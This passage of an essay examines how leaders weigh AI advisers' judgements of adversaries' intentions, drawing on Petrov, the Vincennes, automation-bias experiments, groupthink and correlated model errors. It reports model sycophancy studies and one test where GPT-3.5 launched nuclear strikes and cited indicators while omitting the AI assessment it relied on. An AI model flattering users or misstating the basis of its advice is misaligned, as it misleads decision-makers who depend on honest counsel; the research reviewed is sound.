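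Petrov is the standard example of a man who was right to distrust a machine. But disbelieving an alarm of this kind is nearly always right, because attacks are so rare. Imagine a system that detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on only one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any one night is 1 in 100,000, the odds of an attack after an alarm are about

1/100,000 × 0.99/0.001 ≈ 1/100

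An officer who dismissed every alarm from this system would be right in about 99 cases out of 100, but would also dismiss the real attack. One correct decision therefore can't show whether Petrov had good judgement or a habit of disbelieving alarms.

His reasons are better evidence. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he doubted the satellite technology and that ground-based radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. His main reason concerned American behaviour. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he said in an interview quoted in a document at the National Security Archive. He also mentioned "a funny feeling" in his gut.

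Petrov checked a machine's missile warning against his belief about how the United States would fight. That belief could have been wrong, since a government hoping to kill the Soviet leadership before it could react might have launched only a few missiles at first. But he was judging a physical fact, and radar would show within minutes whether missiles were coming. An official who doubts an AI adviser's assessment that a rival is bluffing has no comparable check to wait for. The case shows that people can catch a technical fault by considering what an adversary would sensibly do, but it doesn't show that they read intent better than machines.

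Petrov's superiors praised him at first. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, they later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post, and he believed the faults in the system had embarrassed senior officers. Officials who expect such treatment have a reason to follow the machine whether or not they trust it.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the correct identification of a civilian airliner by the ship's Aegis combat system.

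The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more complicated account. Aegis had picked up the airliner's civilian transponder signal, but an operator also picked up a military signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and wrongly matched it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft sometimes transmitted both kinds of signal. He had a sailor check the civilian flight schedule, but the sailor missed Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved a change of time zone.

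The crew also believed the aircraft was diving towards them, but the official inquiry found it was climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed sailors who had misread the radar data under the strain of combat. But the computer may have contributed. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the airliner's track number had been swapped with another aircraft's, which could have led the crew to read the wrong plane's altitude. After the inquiry, the defence secretary promised changes to the displays.

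The crew of the Vincennes thought they were going by what the computer showed, not overruling it. They were in a battle, expected an attack, and fitted ambiguous data to that expectation, much as the Norwegians had fitted the German ships' course to theirs in 1940. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* recounts that another American ship, the USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

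The Vincennes case is about identity more than intent. Recognising the aircraft as an airliner would have settled the question of intent, because airliners don't attack warships. The crew would still have had to work out whether an F-14 pilot meant to attack, frighten them or take a look. But the case does show that correct data may not change the minds of people who expect an attack. Leaders who expect one could likewise dismiss an AI adviser's correct report that a rival is holding its annual exercise.

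### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues wanted to know whether future officers handle a machine's advice better than other people do. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten real ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After answering, participants usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also said that the adviser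 had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

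Kahn and colleagues also give higher switching rates, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, without explaining why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

The cadets were also harder to mislead than the public. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while testing made little difference to the public. Cadets treated advice from an AI and from a human almost identically, so the experiment may have measured how they treat advice in general.

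The figures of about 45 per cent do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The figures appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Such a cadet had nothing to change, but the method counts him as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

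The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, the two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the statistical analysis controlled for the other differences.

### Knowing a little about AI

The public sample came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The experiment included about 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per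 cent for those with the most.

Beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know it well are more selective. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. A leader who has used a chatbot for a few months might be in the group that trusts AI too much.

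But many of the switches were improvements, because the advice was right about half the time. A smaller result from Horowitz and Kahn is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, they counted only the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent among those with little background in AI to nearly 70 per cent among those with a lot. This suggests that experience can help people tell good advice from bad, and so reduce both errors at once.

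### Putting people in Petrov's position

An undergraduate thesis, unlike those two experiments, asked people to judge what an adversary would do, in a situation modelled on Petrov's. Its 113 participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the student had written but presented as the work of an AI system trained on military data.

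After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those whose AI had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

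Those percentages probably mean about 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same assessment from a human expert, so people might have deferred to any adviser with a good record. The experiment is still the closest of these to the problem leaders face, because the AI was predicting a government's decision and participants could see evidence that contradicted its prediction.

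The student also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times under each condition. Without the AI assessment, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With an assessment from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the decision by citing the indicators and didn't mention the AI assessment. Both models are long out of date, but current ones could be tested for the same omission. If an AI adviser presents another system's warning as its own conclusion, a leader may think the two systems reached it independently.

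### Experiments with military personnel

Experiments with military personnel have mostly found less deference than critics of military AI expected. The largest, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a realistic copy of an AI targeting system. It had 2,015 participants, all Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias. One of them, Shereshevsky, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when participants were given more detailed information.

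Hesitating over a strike that might kill many civilians is not necessarily a mistake, whether a human or an AI recommends it. The gap closed because people became more willing to accept the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is good.

Deference can also come from orders. Early press reports claimed that Israeli operators spent only seconds checking targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had decided to accept. If a government's rules tell staff to act on any warning above 70 per cent, they will do so whether or not they believe the warning.

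*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets were to shoot only after "positive identification of hostile intent". Some films carried labels like those an AI system might add to objects on the screen, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see whether the stranger was aiming a rifle. Their task was simpler than judging an adversary's intentions in a crisis, because a leader can't see whether another government is bluffing.

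In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about their trust in AI in October 2023. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, apparently about the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses. The officers said they would trust AI more if it was very precise, kept humans involved and operated under international rules. They also trusted it more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. Their answers may differ from what they would do in a crisis, and Lushenko did not give them any advice to accept or reject.

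None of these experiments had serving officials use an AI adviser to judge what another government meant to do.

### Learning when to trust an adviser on intent

In the aircraft experiments, participants found out immediately whether their practice answers were right, so they could learn how far to trust their own eyes. Similar feedback could teach users when to trust an AI that identifies aircraft. But users get little feedback on judgements about intent. An official who asks whether a rival's brigade will attack may know the answer in a month, but if the brigade doesn't move, she still won't know whether the rival ever meant to use it.

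Experience may only confirm a leader's initial attitude to the adviser. A leader who mobilises at every warning will almost never conclude that one was false, because he can credit his mobilisation whenever no attack comes. One who ignores warnings will often see them proved wrong, since most crises end without war, and will grow more certain that the system is useless. Two leaders with the same adviser could therefore disagree about it more after several crises than they did at the start, without either having learned how good it is.

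Leaders may also trust an AI adviser's reading of a rival's intentions because it has answered easily checked questions correctly. An adviser that has located a rival's brigade correctly 50 times has shown that it can find tanks, but not that it understands why the rival sent them. Language models make this mistake easy because they can answer both questions in the same confident prose. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during a false missile alarm in 1983, kept the two kinds of question apart by comparing the satellite warning with what he thought an American attack would look like.

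### What time pressure adds

People under time pressure have less chance to notice that advice is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that having to decide quickly also pushes people towards intuitive judgement, and that a future Petrov with too much confidence in AI might rely on it instead of thinking the problem through. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. But in those rounds the aircraft were harder to see and people had less time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

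Under pressure, people sometimes rely on what they already expect rather than on the machine, as the crew of the Vincennes seem to have done. A leader in a hurry may fall back on whichever answer comes most easily, whether that is the AI's forecast or an old conviction about the adversary. If the two agree, he will have little reason to look further.

Petrov had only minutes to decide because missiles fly fast. Most judgements about intent allow more time, and Kennedy spent days debating what to do about the missiles in Cuba. Products marketed as cutting a decision cycle from 24 hours to minutes could lead a government to hurry when the adversary has set no deadline. In the student's experiment, participants had to choose between launching and not launching before the clock ran out. They could not take a limited step and wait for the other side's answer, as Kennedy did.

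## Groupthink and false agreement among advisers

A leader in a crisis usually hears from several advisers, such as ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs. If they all read the adversary the same way, the leader has a reason to believe them, but how good a reason depends on how they came to agree. Their agreement counts for more if they studied the evidence separately than if they talked one another into it, told the leader what he wanted to hear, or put the same question to the same language model.

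### What Janis meant by groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis began studying groupthink after reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and wondering how such able people could have approved it. He modelled the word on George Orwell's "doublethink". Montgomery College's *Groupthink* quotes him as defining it as what happens when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive ingroup" that it overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. The definition describes how a group decides, so a group can fall into groupthink and still be right by luck.

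Groupthink differs from both justified consensus and obedience. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers in ExComm justifiably agreed from the start that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, because they had seen the photographs. In cases of obedience, members doubt the plan but keep quiet because the leader has decided. A secret ballot would expose obedience but might not expose groupthink, because members in groupthink have partly persuaded themselves. In practice, obedience and groupthink are hard to separate, and Janis himself counted self-censorship among the symptoms of groupthink.

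### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. CNM's *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making*, a college textbook chapter, recounts that Kennedy had expected Cubans to greet the invaders as liberators. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, wrote memos against the plan but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. The president's brother Robert had told him privately that the president had made up his mind.

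Eighteen months later, many of the same men handled the missile crisis very differently. Kennedy stayed away from some of the early meetings so that his advisers would speak freely. They split into smaller groups, wrote out the cases for a blockade and for an air strike, and criticised each other's papers. Janis concluded that the way the group worked had made the difference, since its members had hardly changed.

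Later writers have questioned both parts of this comparison. In 1998, the psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using newly declassified records and argued that Kennedy's decision owed more to politics than to a wish for harmony. Kennedy had attacked the previous administration for being soft on Castro, and cancelling the invasion would have made him look weak. Robert Kennedy's warning to Schlesinger also looks more like a demand for obedience than groupthink.

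The advisers on the Bay of Pigs invasion also had little independent information. The CIA had planned the invasion and supplied most of the estimates of whether it would work, without involving many of its own analysts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan, and their officers put the odds of success at about 30 per cent, but in the paper sent to senior officials the chance was described as "fair". People who had never met could have reached the same wrong conclusion from the same documents. The Bay of Pigs may therefore be as much a case of correlated error, in which several sources are wrong together because they share data, methods or assumptions, as of groupthink.

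Janis wrote about ExComm before most of Kennedy's secret recordings of its meetings became public. On 27 October most of the group opposed trading away the American missiles in Turkey, but Kennedy kept arguing for a trade. He then agreed with a smaller circle to promise secretly that the missiles would be removed, and did not tell the rest of the group. So the crisis ended well partly because Kennedy disagreed with most of the group and bypassed it.

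Janis also knew how his cases had ended when he chose them, which makes it easy to find faulty procedures behind bad results. When Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested his theory on historical cases in 1992, they found that faulty procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but they found little support for Janis's claim that cohesion causes it. If they are right, a government should worry more about whether anyone has examined the alternatives than about whether its advisers like one another.

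### Whether groups correct hawkish biases

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments to test whether groups cancel out their members' errors. They studied biases that tend to push people towards conflict: reactive devaluation (thinking less of an offer because the adversary made it), the intentionality bias (assuming that the adversary did harm on purpose), and the tendency to gamble to avoid a loss.

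Groups were about as biased as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups that decided as equals, and more diverse groups did no better. Discussion can cancel out errors only if people err in different directions. When most of them already assume that a rival shot down an aircraft on purpose, talking to each other gives them little reason to reconsider.

The experiments are weaker evidence about groupthink in Janis's sense, because people who meet for an experiment lack the loyalties of a president's inner circle. But the experiments show that a group can fail without such loyalties. An AI adviser that joined the discussion would help only if it made different mistakes from the people already there.

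### The arithmetic of correlated error

Suppose a leader asks five advisers whether a rival is bluffing, and each of them is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five advisers are right. The majority is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time, and more advisers would raise the figure towards 100. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

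If the five always err together, the majority is right only when all of them are, so the figure stays at 70. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that as the correlation of errors approaches 1, the accuracy of a committee of any fixed size falls to that of a single member.

Most real panels are somewhere in between. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent advisers that a panel is worth:

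effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation of their errors, which is 0 if one adviser's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if they always err together.

| Correlation (r) | 5 advisers count as | 9 advisers count as | 1,000 advisers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
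| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r, a panel of any size is worth no more than 1/r independent advisers. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand advisers are worth only about ten independent ones.

The formula measures how well errors average out, which is not quite the majority's chance of being right. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a large enough majority still reaches the truth if what its members share only adds noise. The lasting errors come from situations that mislead most members at once.

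Suppose each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time in five crises out of six. In the sixth, the adversary does something the advisers have all learned not to expect, and each is right only 20 per cent of the time. Their average is still 70 per cent. The majority of a thousand such advisers would almost certainly be right in the five ordinary crises and wrong in the sixth, and adding another thousand would not help. Every vote would split about 800 to 200, so the leader could not tell from it which kind of crisis he was in. The American estimate of September 1962 was made in a crisis of the sixth kind, because analysts who all reasoned from Soviet caution were bound to make the same mistake when the Soviets gambled.

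### How far language models share their errors

Officials who never meet may still consult the same model, or models trained on much the same text. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that shared AI systems will leave military commands with too little variety of thought to recognise novelty or deception. The paper does not measure this effect, but other researchers have measured how similar different models' errors are.

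*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. Some of the shared errors may be wrong answers that would also tempt people.

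*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on a narrower subject. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but was often outvoted.

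*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Ten people's answers to the same questions were worth nearly six. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

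Together, the nine models were right 72 per cent of the time, which was no real improvement on the best single model. Individually they averaged 67.5 per cent, so the panel did better than a model picked at random would on average. This advantage matters for judgements about intent, because nobody knows which model is best at them. Asking several models is still sensible, as long as the leader doesn't treat their answers as independent opinions. Kohli's sentences were often ambiguous, and some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

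Forecasting is closer to what a leader needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the formula makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two models answered every question with something close to 50 per cent, for unrelated reasons, both would be about 0.5 too low whenever the event happened and about 0.5 too high whenever it didn't, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly. Some of the 0.77 comes from scoring the models against the same outcomes, and Spiro does not separate this from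 the part that comes from shared mistakes.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he found that human forecasters had moved no further towards the models than a shared movement towards the truth would explain. The test was weak, with only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. The Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy these models, because they were skilled and much more accurate.

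More troublingly, he also found that before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models later did, above all new technology. He had only five categories of question to compare, however. If models learned such biases from what people had written, then a leader who checks his staff's view against a model's is not getting a fully independent check.

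None of these studies tested judgements about an adversary's intentions. In Li and colleagues' test on the 2026 Iran conflict, the models gave different readings of Washington's intentions, but early on they all predicted that the fighting would soon be contained.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios closer to a crisis but did not measure errors. Groups of students in American graduate programmes had played four simulations, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic, choosing economic, security and political actions from a menu. The researchers gave six models the same briefings and menus. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 when the students' choices were included. The difference is very small, and the simulations have no correct answers, so models that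 made the same choice may all have chosen well.

The models matched the students' choices between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Solopova and colleagues think the models update their strategies differently from people. A simpler explanation may be that the students heard the results of the first round before they chose again, whereas each model had to give its choices for both rounds at once.

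The models' stated reasons were more alike than their choices. All six mostly cited stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation, and seldom cited rivalry. A leader who read six such briefings could think that six advisers had independently judged the situation to be manageable.

### What agreement looks like to the leader

Five independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time all agree in about 17 per cent of cases, and when they do, they are right nearly 99 per cent of the time. If the five always err together, they agree every time but are still right only 70 per cent of the time. A leader who hears one unanimous answer can't tell which kind of panel he has. In Kohli's test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

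Over many questions, how often advisers disagree can help show whether they are judging independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often an independent panel should split. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority will almost always be correct, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61 per cent of the time. A panel that splits much less often than expected is probably not independent, unless the questions were easy. A government could run this check on its AI advisers without knowing any of the right answers, though it would need a good estimate of their accuracy.

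The same mathematics suggests that leaders should be less alarmed by open disagreement. If 14 independent advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, split eight to six, the majority is still right about 85 per cent of the time.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict things such as a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Each person made a guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

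The advisers in this experiment were simple decision programs, each right on 70 per cent of the cases, and a language model wrote up their reasons. The researchers chose programs whose predictions differed. Language models that make the same mistakes would more often give people the kind of unanimous advice that misled them in the experiment, and would less often give them useful dissent.

### When a model returns the leader's own theory

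Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view. It can create false agreement even when a leader consults only one model. Suppose a president suspects that a rival is bluffing, and his staff ask a model to assess "the president's view that the rival is bluffing". The model writes three pages supporting that view, and the president appears to have a second opinion.

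How much a model's agreement should reassure a leader depends on how often it would have agreed if he were wrong. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the adversary is bluffing. If an independent adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time agrees, Bayes' rule raises the figure to 78 per cent. A sycophantic model might agree 95 per cent of the time when the leader is right and 80 per cent of the time when he is wrong, so its agreement should raise the figure only to 64 per cent. Its disagreement should lower the figure to 27 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the independent adviser. A leader who knows that his model flatters him should therefore take its rare objections very seriously.

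Models tend to take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested models on posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When human readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51 per cent of cases on average. In two experiments with about 1,600 people in total, those who received sycophantic answers about a quarrel felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends than those who received non-sycophantic ones. Two governments in a crisis, like two people in a quarrel, each tend to think the other started it, though nobody has repeated the experiments with officials.

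*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested how sycophancy affects people's search for truth. Participants tried to find the rule behind sets of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent found it, nearly five times the share among those who worked with an ordinary GPT model. The model tended to supply examples that fitted what the person already believed, and its users grew more confident as they went on. Even someone who reasons well will become too sure of a theory if they mistake examples chosen to fit it for a fair sample. A leader who believes that a rival always backs down when challenged, and asks an AI adviser for historical examples, could be misled in the same way even if every example were true.

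*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. In the study, 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, from investing money to forecasting the stock market. Each person first stated a leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings on average. It also made them somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite effect.

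A chatbot told to be more sycophantic changed people's views less than the ordinary chatbot did, but even this version did not push them further in the direction they already leaned. People did not prefer it to the ordinary one either. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, and the researchers found no clear sign that newer models are becoming more sycophantic.

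These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared sycophantic advice with different things. The experiment on quarrels compared it with honest advice, the number experiment compared it with unbiased examples, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than an honest one and still better than none, because it mentions some things the user had not considered. But a first leaning in an unfamiliar investment task is easy to give up. A president who has publicly called a rival's threats a bluff has far more reason to hold on to his view, and none of the 30 tasks tested that kind of commitment.

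Sycophancy can even work against groupthink when several officials use AI advisers. If the defence secretary expects an attack, the foreign secretary expects talks, and each asks a model that agrees with its user, they will arrive at the meeting further apart and better prepared to argue their positions. The danger comes when the leader has already made his view known, because his officials then write it into their questions. The models agree with it, and the leader hears what seems to be support from several departments, although all their answers began with his own guess.

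### Dissent without a career to lose

Arthur Schlesinger might have spoken up in the Bay of Pigs meetings in 1961 if he had had less to lose. An AI adviser has no promotion or place in the president's circle to protect, so it might say what a human adviser would not. This is an advantage, provided its developers have not trained it to please.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a Carnegie Endowment exercise they ran, in which experts on technology and the region worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI could break up groupthink by proposing unusual options, attacking the group's preferred plan and checking whether the group had overlooked a major alternative. It could also make groupthink worse, because analysts might hesitate to contradict a system with a reputation for knowing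 everything. One expert compared using such a system to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

The experts in the exercise wanted to weigh the AI assistant's advice against that of the people in the room rather than simply defer to it. This is mildly encouraging, but the assistant was imaginary, and people who had come to discuss the risks of AI were likely to be wary. Chivvis and Kavanagh also point out that the richest departments will probably build the best systems. If every agency relied on the Pentagon's AI adviser, the agencies might agree because they shared the Pentagon's assumptions, much as Kennedy's advisers in 1961 shared the CIA's.

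Unless the president uses the model himself, the career risk may also just move to the official who has to decide whether to bring the model's objection into the meeting. She may find it easier to say "the model raises this problem" than "I think you are wrong", and Tsuchiya and Baba's result suggests that even one dissenting voice could make it easier for others to resist the majority. But an official who is afraid of the president can leave the objection out, or ask the model again until it agrees.

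An objection is also weaker evidence when the adviser risks nothing by making it. A general who tells a president that a plan will fail risks his job, so the president can infer that he means it. A model instructed to object will object to good plans as well as bad ones. Its dissent is what signalling researchers call cheap talk, so the president has to judge it by its content.

Some objections can be judged on their content alone. Kennedy and several of his advisers believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape into the Escambray mountains, which were about 80 miles away across swamp and jungle. A model could have flagged this, and anyone with a map could have confirmed it. Kennedy's expectation that Cubans would welcome the invaders was harder to check because it was a prediction about how people would behave.

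## Empathy and the case for AI advice

The best case for AI advisers starts from the fact that leaders and their analysts already misread adversaries without AI. Acheson did so in 1950, American analysts in September 1962 and Israeli military intelligence in 1973, though all of them were intelligent people with expert colleagues. Even an unexceptional AI system could improve on that record if it made leaders stop and consider how a crisis looked from the other side.

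### Empathy, sympathy and prediction

Empathy here means understanding how a situation looks to the other side. It doesn't require sympathy or agreement. For example, a police negotiator can understand what a kidnapper fears and still want him in prison.

Empathy also differs from prediction. If a rival's brigade exercises at the border every October, an analyst can predict the next exercise without knowing anything about the rival's fears. An analyst who understands those fears very well may still be unable to say what the rival will do, because its government hasn't decided. Empathy is most useful for judging how the rival would react to a step a leader has not yet taken, since the reaction will depend on how the rival sees that step.

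On 16 October 1962, the first day of the missile crisis, Kennedy wondered aloud why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba. He said it was as if the United States had suddenly put a lot of medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be very dangerous. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, pointed out that the United States had done so.

### What Llewellyn Thompson saw

The usual model of an empathetic adviser is Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1957 until the summer of 1962. He had spent many hours with Khrushchev, and he and his wife had stayed at the Soviet leader's country house. He had seen Khrushchev's pride and temper at first hand, but he did not know what Khrushchev was telling his colleagues in private in October 1962.

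Thompson could draw on two letters from Khrushchev. In the first, a long and emotional letter dated 26 October, Khrushchev compared the crisis to a knotted rope that both sides were pulling tighter. He suggested that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade, but he did not plainly offer to remove the missiles. In the letter of the 27th, which Moscow broadcast on the radio, he demanded that the Americans take their missiles out of Turkey. He wrote that Americans worried about Cuba because it was 90 miles away, but Turkey was right next to the Soviet Union.

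President Kennedy thought he would probably have to give up the missiles in Turkey. Thompson disagreed, as Kennedy's secret recordings show. He inferred that Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say "I saved Cuba; I stopped an invasion", and could drop the demand about Turkey if he had that. Answering the first letter and setting the second aside therefore looked worthwhile, and Robert Kennedy, Bundy and others also favoured doing so. Until then the discussion had mostly been about attacking Cuba or trading away the missiles in Turkey. The president's reply stated the terms of the first letter more clearly than Khrushchev had, and called them generally acceptable "as I understand them".

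Khrushchev accepted the next day. This fits Thompson's reading but does not prove it, because Robert Kennedy had also privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Thompson's other judgements that month were mixed. He suspected that Khrushchev's real target was Berlin, and on 27 October he took signs of Soviet flexibility as a reason to push harder. President Kennedy knew Khrushchev much less well, but saw more clearly that most of the world would think a trade over Turkey was fair.

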